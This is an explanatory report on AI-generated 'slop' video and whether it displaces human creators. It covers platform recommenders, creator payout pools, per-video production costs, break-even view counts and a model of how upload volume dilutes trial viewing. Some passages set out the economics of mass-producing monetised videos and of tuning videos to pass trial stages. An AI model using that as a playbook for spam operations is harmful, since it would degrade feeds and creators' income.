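# AI-generated video and the displacement of human creators on video platforms

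## How video platforms choose and pay for videos, and what the displacement claim says

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written instruction. One person can use it to script, voice, illustrate and upload a short video without a camera, then make another with a small change. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook now carry many such videos, and some draw very large audiences. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes a one-minute AI melodrama, viewed 186.5 million times, about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a richer one.

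People who write, film and edit their own videos fear that AI-made videos will keep theirs from being seen. Displacement means a loss of views, income or participation by human creators that would not have happened without AI-made videos. Whether it is happening depends a good deal on how platforms choose which videos to show and how they pay for them.

### How a feed chooses

On TikTok and YouTube Shorts, software called a recommender chooses most of the videos people watch. The app plays one, the viewer watches or swipes, and the app plays another. The recommender works in stages because there are so many videos. On one of China's largest short-video platforms, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them for the individual viewer, and sends 10 to 20 of the highest-ranked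 to the phone.

The score predicts how a viewer will respond to a video. TikTok says its system estimates the chance that the viewer will like, share, comment on, finish or skip each candidate video, or follow its author, and how long the viewer will watch. The system combines these estimates into a single number and sorts the videos by it. It then replaces videos that are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, and applies further rules, such as excluding videos from accounts held by people under 16. YouTube groups its evidence about a video into appeal (whether people chose it), engagement (whether they stayed with it) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). It also measures satisfaction through surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes a prediction of how long a person will spend looking at a post.

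These lists don't include how a video was made. Li and Banks report that Jagjit Chawla, Facebook's vice-president of product, has said the company treats AI slop the same as human-made content. An AI-made video should therefore do as well as a filmed one if people watch both to the end.

Platforms have no viewing record for a new video, so they show it to a small group first and show it more widely only if that group responds well. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for short videos that draws new videos from a separate pool. Over each video's first few hundred showings, the system updates its estimate of how often that video satisfies viewers.

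### How creators earn

YouTube has over 3 million creators in its payment programme and pays them a percentage of revenue. For long videos, this is 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the page where the video plays, so a creator's earnings from long videos depend on the ads on their own videos.

Shorts work differently because their ads run between videos. YouTube adds up the month's ad revenue, takes out a portion for music licences, and puts the rest of the money associated with videos by creators who share in ad revenue into a Creator Pool. It divides the pool in each country by share of "engaged views", the views that count towards pay, and each creator keeps 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's hypothetical example, Shorts earn £100,000 from ads and get 100 million engaged views. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, so £10,000 goes to music and £90,000 to the pool. A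 Short with 1 million engaged views is allocated 1% of the pool, or £900, and its creator keeps £405.

Pooling matters for displacement because each creator's pay depends on everybody else's views. Suppose that AI channels inside the programme add 25 million engaged views to YouTube's example, with the same mix of music, while the ad money stays at £100,000. The human creator still has 1 million views, but now out of 125 million, so the allocation falls to £720 and the pay to £324, a fifth less. The human creator would get the same £324 if the AI channels lost the right to earn. YouTube keeps the revenue associated with unpaid channels' views out of the pool, to retain it or spend it on music, so the pool would shrink to £72,000. The loss disappears only if the extra views bring in extra ad money. How much they bring in is an empirical question, and the fixed total assumed here is the most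 pessimistic case.

Creators also earn money from subscriptions. YouTube (2026) puts 30% of net revenue from Premium, its ad-free subscription, into pools for creators, and 60% of net revenue from the cheaper Premium Lite. It divides the pools according to subscribers' watch time and views, then applies the same 55% and 45% rates. Creators therefore receive between 13.5% and 16.5% of net Premium revenue and between 27% and 33% of net Premium Lite revenue, depending on the mix of Shorts and long videos. The announcement also raised the threshold for sharing in Shorts revenue. From 1 February 2027, a channel will need 10 million Shorts views in the previous 90 days.

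The other model is a fixed creator fund. TikTok opened one in 2020 with $200 million, and Pappas (2020), in *Introducing the $200M TikTok Creator Fund*, expected it to pass $1 billion in the United States within three years. Because the fund did not grow with viewing, each new member left less for the others. Platformer's *How creator funds fall short for creators*, written about 18 months after the launch, describes how the rate paid to Hank Green, a popular maker of educational videos, fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5. The cause was ordinary growth in the number of creators, with no AI involved. As TikTok was closing the fund, Fortune (2023) reported that creators complained of "mere pennies".

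Its successor pays for original videos longer than a minute. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists four factors in the formula: originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement. It gives no percentage, so outsiders cannot calculate a creator's share as they can on YouTube. Members need 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days.

### What counts as AI slop

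AI slop is low-effort AI-generated content made in bulk to collect views or money. In an AI-assisted video, a person decides the content and uses AI for part of the work, such as the captions, a background image or a translated voice track. A human creator is a person or team who conceives and makes their own videos, with or without AI tools.

Many viewers define slop differently. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted them by theme. Most of them, 305, concerned defects in the content, such as melted bodies, misspelled signs, cruelty to animals and plots that make no sense. In 35, users objected to the content's origin and considered a video slop because no human had made it, however good it looked or kind its message. Sixty-eight expressed enjoyment, and some of these said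 the content they liked was too good to be called slop. One defender of mixed human and AI work asked why using AI, unlike using other tools, should be "disqualifying by default".

Li and Banks conclude that slop is a "fuzzy set", a category with degrees of membership, and they include "audience-contested" in their definition. Their sample leans hostile, since people who write "AI slop" on a forum are usually complaining, and one researcher did the initial coding. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many viewers dislike such videos. It is good evidence for the narrower point that people disagree about what counts as slop, because even the complainers disagree.

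The dispute also involves established creators. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many began to reconsider their own practice after Hank Green, whose TikTok rate had halved, made headlines for using AI. By the definitions above, Green is a human creator whatever tools he uses. Someone who judges by origin might count his AI-assisted videos as AI-made, which would raise the count of AI videos in a feed. YouTube instead considers whether videos are mass-produced when it decides which may earn money.

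### Three shares that people confuse

Figures about AI video usually report one of three fractions. Upload share is the AI-made fraction of the videos that people post, view share the AI-made fraction of the views, and revenue share the AI-made fraction of the money that platforms pay out. Take an invented platform on a single day:

| | AI-made | Human-made | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos posted | 500 | 500 | 50% |
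| Views | 1 million | 9 million | 10% |
| Payments to creators | £300 | £9,700 | 3% |

The average AI video on this platform gets 2,000 views and the average human one 18,000. Human videos get an even larger share of payments than of views, because many of the AI channels are too small or too new to earn money. A headline saying that half of the platform is AI would be true of uploads but badly wrong about what people watch. AI's share of views can also be larger than its share of uploads, as with the ginger cat, which was a single upload.

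Something like the invented case has happened on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models. Tangermann (2026), in *The Economy Has Spoken*, reports that AI-generated items have flooded the site and almost nobody buys them, so AI's share of uploads far exceeds its share of revenue. The comparison with video is only partial, because a CGTrader buyer looks for a particular item and pays for it, while a video viewer is shown the next clip without choosing it or paying for it.

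The AI share of views does not measure displacement either. If people on the invented platform would have watched 9.4 million human-made videos had there been no AI videos, human creators have lost 400,000 views, about 4%, and the other 600,000 AI views are extra watching. If they would have watched 10 million, the loss is the full million. The table is the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires a comparison with a world, or a group of viewers, without the AI videos.

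### The claim as a chain

Stated in full, the claim that AI slop will displace human creators has four links, and each can fail.

1. Cheap production raises uploads. This fails if the money is missing, because even a video that costs pennies loses money when nobody watches it, and the payment thresholds shut out small channels. Or operators who already churned out videos by hand may merely change tools and post about as many as before.

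2. The extra uploads win exposure. A recommender that ranks on predicted response ought to drop videos that people swipe away, however many arrive. YouTube tells creators to put quality before quantity and warns that frequently posting videos that do not resonate can hurt a channel's performance over time. That is a deterrent for somebody with one channel to protect. An operator with fifty disposable ones has less to fear from it.

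3. Human creators lose views or income, and some stop. The losses may be small if AI videos mostly add viewing time or take it from other AI videos. Stopping is a further step, since people also make videos for reasons other than money, and those who never start leave no trace in the data.

4. Moderation does not catch up. Platforms do remove channels and stop payments. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube ended 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. The same report has complaints from human owners of faceless channels, whose makers never appear on screen, that the crackdown hit them too. A defence can therefore break the chain and still cost human creators income.

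The strong version of the claim requires all four links to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. Weaker versions can be true even if a link fails. Displacement might be severe in one genre, such as history, and absent overall. A Reddit user whom Li and Banks quote found it "basically impossible to find decent content with ACTUAL history".

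Creators make the displacement claim most forcefully. After YouTube announced in August 2026 that it would change how it counts views, creators warned of a deluge of AI slop (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*). MrBeast, one of the most successful YouTubers, has said he fears that AI replicas could undermine his livelihood. Some viewers back creators with small-scale campaigning, such as the Reddit users who wrote about signing petitions, mass reporting and cancelling subscriptions.

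Platforms are among those who doubt the displacement claim. They argue, roughly, that the recommender follows the audience, so videos people do not want will be recommended less. Li and Banks note that some scholars see AI slop as meeting demand for very specific content that humans cannot or will not make at scale. If that is right, much of it takes little from human creators. Both sides have money at stake. Platforms sell advertising around whatever people watch, and Google has built its own video generator, Veo 3, into YouTube Shorts. Yet YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing AI slop as a priority for 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ranking alone will deal with it.

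## Working out what a mass-produced video costs and earns

The first step in the displacement claim is that cheap production raises uploads, but an operator will keep uploading only while the average video earns more than it costs to make. Costs are easier to work out than earnings because AI companies publish their prices.

### Three ways to make a video without a camera

A video model generates moving pictures, usually with sound, from a written description. Google charges developers $0.40 a second for the standard version of its Veo 3.1 model, $0.10 for Fast and $0.05 for Lite, all at 720p. Thirty seconds of footage therefore costs $12, $3 or $1.50. An earlier model, Veo 2, cost $0.50 a second according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*, and *Google Cuts Veo 3 Video AI Pricing, Adds Vertical and 1080p Support* reports a later cut in the price of Veo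 3 Fast from $0.40 to $0.15. Some clips come out wrong, which raises the cost of a finished video. An operator who keeps one take in three pays three times the list price for the footage used.

A narrated slideshow is cheaper. The operator has a language model write a script, a speech model read it out and an image model draw the pictures. Google charges 3.36 cents for a picture and about a fifth of a cent for ten seconds of speech. A one-minute slideshow with ten pictures costs about 35 cents, nearly all of it for the pictures, and a ten-minute one with sixty pictures costs about $2.15. Google's speech price will double in January 2027, which will add a little over a cent to the one-minute version.

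In the newest method, a language model writes a program that calculates what each frame should look like, and a computer runs the program and saves the frames as a video file, without using a video model. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了*, a Chinese technology column, explains that the program represents a camera move or a fade as a number that changes with time. The method suits diagrams, moving text and simple animation. It spread after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Two days later, 量子位's *Opus 5.5代码直出视频刷屏！审美暴打GPT* (2026) described a user's 78-second animation that took 45 minutes to make. By 8 October, Anthropic had added a feature called Motion to Claude that makes animated explainer videos from text and images, according to gen-ai.news' *Claude can now generate animated explainer videos and live data dashboards* (2026). The number of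 these videos posted is unknown because the platforms have published no count.

Several research groups have measured the cost of such a video. The model writes the program, builds the film, looks for errors such as text covering a picture, and tries again. *CodeReel* (2026) recorded 123 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found that a finished film took a median of 10 builds, 11 minutes and $2.85 in model fees. *Reels-RSI* (2026) let an agent make 30-second explainers from one sentence each, with nobody reviewing them, for $0.56 to $1.29 apiece. Over all its unattended runs, 105 videos cost $82.72, about 79 cents each.

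The choice of model matters most. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tested nine AI systems on the same 239 video tasks and found average costs from $0.32 to $15.38 per task. The most expensive system was Opus 5.5, the model that started the craze. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $0.47 per task and scored 3.9 for quality, while the top system, GPT-6 Astra, cost $8.19 and scored 4.1. An operator who cares about volume would pick DeepSeek. Costs are still falling. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of that rereading by 60% compared with the previous Opus. *EcoVid* (2026) uses ordinary software for routine bookkeeping, which cuts model fees by up to 57% per video.

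Videos made from real footage haven't become as cheap to produce. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to edit raw footage into a finished cut. An average run cost $20.90 with Claude Opus 5 and $41.27 with Claude Fable 5.1, and took nearly an hour with either model. Someone also had to film the footage. Costs have therefore fallen most for animation, explainers and narrated stories, so creators in those genres face the cheapest competition.

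### The maker's time

Once the model fees are a dollar or two, the larger expense is usually a person's time. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) gives the clearest before-and-after figures. Zou's team has made professional short videos for more than ten years, and a five-minute science video built on motion graphics used to take it five days. With code-drawn video and Zou checking each one, the team can now make three to five a day, or twenty if it skips the checks and only wants the videos to look good.

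These numbers come from one experienced team's account of its own work, and a beginner might do worse. A rough estimate can assume an eight-hour day and an illustrative rate of $20 an hour. The old video took 40 hours, so it cost $800. At four a day, a checked video takes two hours and costs $40, while an unchecked one takes 24 minutes and costs $8.

By this estimate, the tools cut the cost of a careful video about twentyfold, from $800 to $40, and making it without that care cuts the cost by another factor of five, to $8. Human creators can get most of this saving too. A science presenter who uses the tools and checks the result makes an AI-assisted video for five times the cost of slop, instead of a hundred times with the old method.

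An operator can remove even the 24 minutes by automating the whole process, with some loss of quality. In *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do*, by Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 21 people gave the model the same vague one-line request for a 15-second video about their own newsletter and scored the result. The median score was 6 out of 10, with six people giving 8 or above and six giving 3 or below. Karo concluded that one vague prompt often produces a decent first draft but rarely a finished video. Viewers scrolling past may be easier to please than people rating videos about their own newsletters.

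### How many views pay for a video

A video breaks even when its views earn what it cost to make:

views needed = 1,000 × cost per video ÷ revenue per thousand views

Revenue per thousand views is hard to find. YouTube publishes the percentages it pays but not a going rate, because the rate depends on what advertisers bid. There are a few clues for short videos. Hank Green's pay from TikTok's old creator fund fell to 2.5 cents per thousand views. YouTube's hypothetical example for Shorts pays £405 for a million engaged views, or roughly 50 cents per thousand, but YouTube chose round numbers to explain the method.

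A third clue comes from Mark Lawrence Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines who makes AI videos about a kitten and its muscular father. He told NPR in August 2025 that he had made $9,000 in his best month and that his videos had nearly 500 million total views, according to Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. If all those views had come in that month, he would have earned about 1.8 cents per thousand. His actual rate that month must have been higher, since some of the views came in other months. That leaves 2.5 cents per thousand views as a plausible low figure and 50 cents as a generous one.

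The table applies both rates to short videos. The first four rows count only model fees, on the assumption that the operator has automated the rest. The last row counts a day's work by hand at $20 an hour.

| Short video | Cost | Views needed at 2.5 cents per thousand | Views needed at 50 cents per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute narrated slideshow | $0.35 | 14,000 | 700 |
| 30-second code-drawn explainer | $1 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
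| 30 seconds from Veo 3.1 Lite | $1.50 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 seconds from standard Veo 3.1 | $12 | 480,000 | 24,000 |
| One day's work by hand | $160 | 6,400,000 | 320,000 |

At either rate, the slideshow needs several hundred times fewer views than the hand-made video. But at the low rate it still needs 14,000 views, more than most videos from unknown channels get.

If advertising on long videos brings in $4 per thousand views after deductions, the creator's 55% share is $2.20. At that rate, Zou's old five-day video would need about 364,000 views to cover its $800 cost. With *CodeReel*'s $2.85 in model fees added to the cost of the maker's time, a checked video would need about 19,500 views and an unchecked one about 4,900. If advertisers paid half as much, these view counts would double.

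### Why operators bet on volume

Break-even points describe an average video, and hardly any video is average. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis by Mathias Bärtl in which the top 3% of YouTube channels took more than 85% of the views. The same analysis found that about 96.5% of creators who wanted to live on ads could not reach the US poverty line. When a few videos get most of the views, a typical upload earns next to nothing and the occasional hit pays for the rest:

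expected profit per video = chance of a hit × earnings of a hit − cost

Suppose a hit gets 5 million views and earns $2,500, at 50 cents per thousand views, and the pennies other videos earn are negligible. A $1 code-drawn explainer breaks even if one in 2,500 becomes a hit, while a $160 hand-made video needs one in 16. Now suppose the hand-made video is so much better that it has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a hit, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the cheap one. The cheap video makes an expected profit of $1.50, while the hand-made one makes an expected loss of $35 despite being fifty times as likely to succeed. Quality raises the odds, but the economic case for slop is that an operator can make 160 cheap videos for the price of one good one.

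Uploading more videos makes an operator's total more predictable, but doesn't improve the odds of any single video. If each video has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, an operator who uploads 1,000 videos has a 37% chance of getting no hits, and one who uploads 3,000 has a 5% chance. Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, described the aim to NPR as winning the "algorithmic lottery".

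The result depends heavily on the pay rate. At 2.5 cents per thousand views, the same hit earns $125, and the $1 explainer loses about 87 cents on average. The calculation also treats the videos as independent, although a thousand videos from one template will all fail if viewers dislike the template. If the platform closes the channel, even the hits stop earning money. The calculation underestimates what human creators earn because it counts only ad revenue and omits sponsors and loyal subscribers, who pay for quality.

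### Why cheaper production brings more videos and little lasting profit

If a video that costs $1 to make earns $2.50 on average, other people will start making similar ones, because anyone can buy the same tools. Each new upload competes for the same viewers and ad money, which lowers the average earnings per video. Newcomers keep arriving until no profit is left, a process economists call free entry.

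If the mass-produced videos in a genre earn a total of $100,000 a month in creator pay and each costs $40 to make, uploads can grow to 2,500 a month before the average video only breaks even. If the cost drops to $1, uploads can grow to 100,000. In general, uploads settle at total pay divided by the cost per video. Operators as a group spend the whole $100,000 either way and end up no richer, but viewers and the recommender have forty times as many videos to sort through. Zou and Xu make a related point about the subsidies that platforms pay to new channels. A producer's margin is the subsidy minus the production cost, so as the cost approaches zero, the margin approaches the full subsidy and draws in more producers. They also model how the extra videos affect a platform's trial viewing.

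Mass-producing content for ad revenue is older than generative AI. Zou and Xu describe Demand Media, an American company that in 2009 found search terms with high ad prices and paid freelancers $15 to $20 apiece for matching articles and videos. It produced more than 4,000 a day. At $15 each, 4,000 pieces cost $60,000 in fees, while 4,000 short videos at the average cost in *Reels-RSI* would cost about $3,150.

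Real markets differ from the simple result in a few ways. The first operators to use a new method can do well for some months because entry takes time, and the code-drawn wave is only about ten weeks old. Operators who are better at judging what will spread stay profitable even when the average newcomer breaks even. Some people enter at a loss because they have heard only about the winners, and those who sell guides to the trade earn money whether or not their buyers do. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, found makers in India, Vietnam and the Philippines learning the trade from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on the messaging app Telegram.

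The cost of a video also depends on where its maker lives, because it includes what the maker could earn elsewhere. Garilao spends one or two hours on each clip. He made $9,000 in one month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level jobs he expected to find after graduating. For a 2,000-hour year, those jobs would pay less than about $4.50 an hour. He could therefore keep working for a return that would make an American creator give up. So free entry probably shifts production towards countries with low wages, as well as towards full automation.

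Free entry limits how many videos operators upload, but the share of ad money that goes to mass-produced videos depends on how many views the recommender gives them. If it gives them very few, the $100,000 in the example shrinks, and operators upload fewer videos.

### What makers say they earn

People who believe AI video is easy money could point to Garilao, who makes one or two clips a day, has nearly 600,000 subscribers, and writes the dialogue by thinking of something random that he finds funny. He is fairly hands-on by the standards of the trade, and other channels post far more often. The top channels earn more. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports an estimate by the video-editing company Kapwing that 278 AI-only channels, which it picked from among the most popular on YouTube, earn about $117 million a year in total.

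Reporters and researchers find these people because they succeeded, so their earnings are a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect. In *How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel* (Karo and Rusnok), Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer, describes two of his channels that earned nothing. On one, Left No Trace, AI chose the topics, wrote the scripts and made the videos, and nobody watched them before they were posted. It posted 42 Shorts in three and a half weeks and got 1,609 views and 5 subscribers. On the other, about Czech history, Rusnok approved every storyboard and reworked most of the videos, and the most popular one got 745 views.

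Rusnok was launching a video-making tool on the day the article appeared, which gave him a reason to make full automation look bad. He had also designed Left No Trace to break his own rules for good work. The zeros he reported are still easy to believe, since they make his other channel look bad too. At 38 views per Short, the whole run would have earned about 80 cents at the generous rate, even if YouTube had let the channel into its payment programme.

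This doesn't refute the case for volume. With a 1 in 1,000 chance per video, 42 uploads have only a 4% chance of including a hit, so they are likely to all fail even if the strategy is profitable on average. Anecdotes therefore can't show whether it is profitable. Testing such long odds requires thousands of uploads or a platform's own records.

Most operators probably earn almost nothing, then, and a few earn a great deal. People keep uploading in large numbers because they hope for a hit and a failed video costs them very little.

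### What limits the scale

Computing power does little to limit the output of code-drawn video. *Reels-RSI* ran all its experiments on one laptop and one consumer subscription, and each 30-second video took between four and ten minutes. At that rate, one process running continuously could make roughly 150 to 370 videos a day. Video-model clips cost more. Making a thousand 30-second videos a day with Veo 3.1 Lite would cost $1,500 a day. Prices may rise for a while, since some are currently promotional.

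Account rules are a bigger obstacle. A channel that averaged 38 views per Short, as Left No Trace did, would have to post about 261,000 Shorts, or about 2,900 a day, to reach YouTube's coming threshold of 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. At 79 cents each, those Shorts would cost more than $200,000, for views worth about $5,000. The threshold therefore excludes the many operators who never get a hit.

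Successful channels can still lose their pay. *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* (Southern, 2026) reports that YouTube has named three kinds of content that can lead to this. By Constantin's count, the 16 channels that YouTube shut down had averaged nearly 300 million views each. Income this concentrated is exposed to enforcement, because a platform can reach most of the money by reviewing only its biggest channels. The expected earnings from a hit fall in proportion to the chance that the platform stops payment first. The $1 explainer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $2,500 still breaks even if YouTube withholds 60% of the hit money. If YouTube withholds half, the profit is 25 cents a video.

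Operators can spread that risk over many accounts, and some platforms have responded to similar tactics by capping uploads. Zou and Xu mention Amazon, which in September 2023 limited each self-publishing account to three new books a day. A cap raises operators' costs because they have to open and maintain more accounts to post more.

Viewer fatigue is the limit with the least evidence behind it. If people tire of a format, each new copy is less likely to be a hit, and the operator needs a new idea. Garilao's best month came when he added "Italian brainrot" characters, then-popular AI-made figures such as a shark in trainers, to his kitten videos. This suggests that income depends on catching passing trends. Rusnok writes that on Left No Trace the subjects changed from one Short to the next, but the structure of the videos barely did. Finding the next format takes judgement, and Zou and Xu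 argue that AI still can't decide for a producer what to say. If they are right, the cost of a successful channel includes a person's time, and the dollar spent making each video is the smallest part of that cost.

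## Working out when volume defeats a recommender's selection

Even when a failed video cost its maker very little, it used up viewers' time. The recommender can only find out whether people like a new video by showing it to some of them, who could have been watching a video with a good record. When uploads multiply, the platform has to test each video less or use more of its viewers' time on tests. Zou and Xu argued in October 2026 that neither response works for long and that selection fails once uploads grow past a certain multiple. They chose their numbers to show the mechanism, so the multiple needs checking against what platforms do.

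### How trial viewing works

In the trial viewing Zou and Xu describe, a platform first shows a video by an unknown creator to about a hundred people who may be interested. If it does better than the average for similar videos, the platform shows it to about five hundred, and then to larger groups. A video that falls short at any stage goes no further. The sizes are illustrative and come from Zou and Xu's experience in the industry. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), which simulates a platform, uses almost the same sizes, about 100 showings and then about 500.

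*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) treats a video on Facebook Reels as new until it has reached 10,000 users. Kwai, the Chinese company Kuaishou's short-video app, picks 200 viewers for each new video, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). ShareChat, an Indian app that receives about 2 million new posts a day, reserves places in users' feeds so that each post gets a minimum number of views. *Crafting Tomorrow* (Saket, Agarwal and Mehrotra, 2024) found that raising this minimum helped more posts go on to succeed, but each increase helped less than the one before.

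Showing a video once reveals little about its quality. Jeon and colleagues report that viewers click like on only about 1% of the videos recommended to them. Suppose that 1% of viewers like an ordinary video and 2% like an excellent one. After 100 showings each, 37% of the ordinary videos and 13% of the excellent ones will have no likes. Viewers finish videos more often than they like them, so completions separate good videos from bad ones in fewer showings. In one ShareChat test of new posts, more than a quarter of showings ended in a nearly complete play.

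The recommender also has to account for uncertainty in its scores. If it keeps a single score for each video and the score starts too low, it never shows the video and never gets the data to correct the score. Jeon and colleagues tested Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible scores for each video, draws one at random and ranks the video by it. A video with little data has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high score and gets a few viewers. The range narrows as the video gets more views. New videos on Reels got more traffic under this method, and viewers liked and finished them more often.

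Sorting in layers seems to work. Alibaba gives each new product on its shopping platform one of three levels of exposure, with rules for moving between them. *AliBoost* (2025) reports that the number of hits fell by over 11% when engineers removed the rule that drops weak products, and by over 8% when they removed the rule that promotes strong ones.

### Why attention runs out

Zou and Xu put a ceiling on what a platform can learn about each new video:

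information per new video ≤ c × ε × X ÷ N

X is the number of views on the platform in a day, and ε is the share of them the platform can use for trials, so εX is the number of trial views. The average information about quality that one trial view provides is c, measured in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. N is the number of new videos. Viewers' time sets the numerator, which doesn't grow just because uploads do. If N grows a hundredfold, each video gets a hundredth of the information.

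If uploads grow k-fold and the platform keeps the same total number of trial viewers, each video gets 1/k as many as before. Suppose 60% of viewers finish a good video, 50% finish a mediocre one, and the platform promotes any video that at least 55% of its trial viewers finish. With 100 trial viewers each, the good video passes 87% of the time and the mediocre one 18%. With 10 each, the figures are 63% and 38%. With one each, they are 60% and 50%, so the trial is little better than choosing at random.

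Alternatively, the platform can keep 100 viewers per video and let trials take k times as much of everyone's time. If trials take 10% of viewing today, a tenfold rise in uploads would fill the entire feed with untested videos, and people would notice long before that. Saket and colleagues found that new posts perform worse than established ones because the system has no viewing data to match them with the right people. They concluded that platforms need to cap how much new material they show.

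Su, Wang and colleagues at Google (2023) faced the same arithmetic in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*. They wanted to measure what happens when a short-video platform tests more new videos, using 5% of its users. Spread over the whole catalogue, those users would barely change which videos succeed, so the researchers gave them their own 5% of the videos.

A platform can also leave most new videos untested, although Zou and Xu say it has only these two paths and the compromises between them. Pinterest, an image-sharing site with over half a billion users, does this. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible to explore every upload and describes a system that picks a promising subset. If the system picked at random, each trial would be as accurate as before, but after a tenfold rise in uploads nine good videos in ten would never get a viewer. How well selection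 works therefore depends heavily on what the platform can know about a video before anyone has watched it.

### Why accurate trials can still fail

Dilution harms selection even if the trials stay as accurate as before. Suppose trial viewing passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. The table compares a day when 500 of 10,000 uploads are good with a day when 500 of 1,000,000 are.

| | 10,000 uploads | 1,000,000 uploads |
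|---|---|---|
| Good videos | 500 (5%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Good videos that pass | 450 | 450 |
| Mediocre videos that pass | 950 | 99,950 |
| Good share of those that pass | 32% | 0.45% |

The trial rejects nine in ten mediocre videos on both days, but there are so many more on the second day that 99,950 get through instead of 950. The number of good videos that get through is 450 each day. If the next layer has a fixed number of viewers, each good video gets about a seventieth as many on the second day as on the first.

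Zou and Xu combine the two effects, noisier trials and dilution, in a toy model with three layers. At the start, 5% of new videos are good, and each video gets 100 viewers in the first layer, 500 in the second and 2,500 in the third. Each layer's total viewer budget stays fixed as uploads grow.

| Growth in uploads | What grows | Good videos in the top pool |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3× | Mediocre videos only | Almost all |
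| 10× | Mediocre videos only | About 12% |
| 100× | Mediocre videos only | About 0.1% |
| 100× | Good and mediocre videos equally | About 10% |
| 3× | Videos tuned to just pass the trials | About 7% |

When uploads rise a hundredfold, the three layers only double the share of good videos, whether that share starts at 0.05% or 5%. Each video then gets one viewer in the first layer, so hardly any selection happens there.

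The tuned videos matter more for a platform today because they defeat its selection at a multiple of volume it would otherwise withstand. A trial mostly measures how viewers respond to the cover and the first three seconds, which Zou and Xu call the taste at the entrance. An operator can work on those and neglect the rest of the video. Adding trial viewers doesn't help, because it only makes the measurement of that opening more precise.

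Zou and Xu also tried halving and doubling each parameter. Good videos' share of the top pool fell below half once uploads had grown between 3 and 40 times, depending on the setting. In the case most favorable to the platform, they doubled the share of good videos, the gap in completion rates and the number of trial viewers together. Good videos then kept at least half of the top pool until uploads had grown between 50 and nearly 200 times, but viewers had to spend 20% of their time on trials.

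The paper describes all its parameters as illustrative and bases its argument on the fact that testing uses attention, which is limited. An accompanying animated demonstration shows viewers, advertisers and creators leaving as selection fails, but its rules have not been calibrated to real data. The direction of the result is convincing, but the range of 3 to 40 is too wide for a platform to determine whether it has a problem this year.

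In the model, a "good" video is one that more people finish, whether a person or an AI made it. Most human uploads are mediocre by this measure. The model therefore shows how volume could bury good videos, but this hurts human creators only to the extent that they made those videos.

The top pool is also only part of what people watch. Much of a feed comes from videos and creators that have already done well, so a bad batch of new videos does its harm gradually. The platform can also correct some of its mistakes. If a mediocre video happens to do well with 100 viewers, it will do worse with the next 100,000, and the recommender will detect the drop. But the platform can't correct the mistake of dropping a good video after 10 viewers, because it collects no more data on that video.

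### How much platforms spend on testing

Zou and Xu's hundredfold growth is based on how fast their own team can work when it skips its checks, so it is a poor guide to how many more videos a platform receives. The AI share of uploads is a better guide. If AI-made videos are a fraction s of uploads and people post as many of their own videos as before, total uploads have grown by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s).

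Chen and colleagues' system gives each new video on Kwai 200 viewers and takes up 2% of all showings. The table starts from these figures and assumes they described the platform before any AI videos arrived.

| AI share of uploads | Growth in uploads | Viewers per new video at 2% of showings | Showings needed to keep 200 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 100 | 4% |
| 67% | 3× | 67 | 6% |
| 90% | 10× | 20 | 20% |
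| 99% | 100× | 2 | 200%, impossible |

A platform where half the uploads are AI-made has doubled its intake, and it could absorb that by giving up another 2% of the feed. At 90%, intake has grown tenfold and absorbing it would take another 18%, which is a much harder choice. The table also shows how much the baseline matters, because a platform that starts with 2% of its showings on trials has five times as much room as one that starts at Zou and Xu's 10%.

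Kwai's margin may still be narrower than it looks. Its users upload over 4 million videos a day, and giving each video 200 viewers takes 800 million assignments. The system assigns each viewer at most 10 new videos, looking one day ahead. If 100 million people opened the app every day, the system could make a billion assignments, so uploads could grow by only a quarter before it reached its limit. Chen and colleagues say that only about 30% of users visit on a given day. If that applies to the 100 million, the system already can't give every video 200 viewers. When the engineers ran the system without the limit on videos per viewer, it assigned more than 10,000 new videos to some users.

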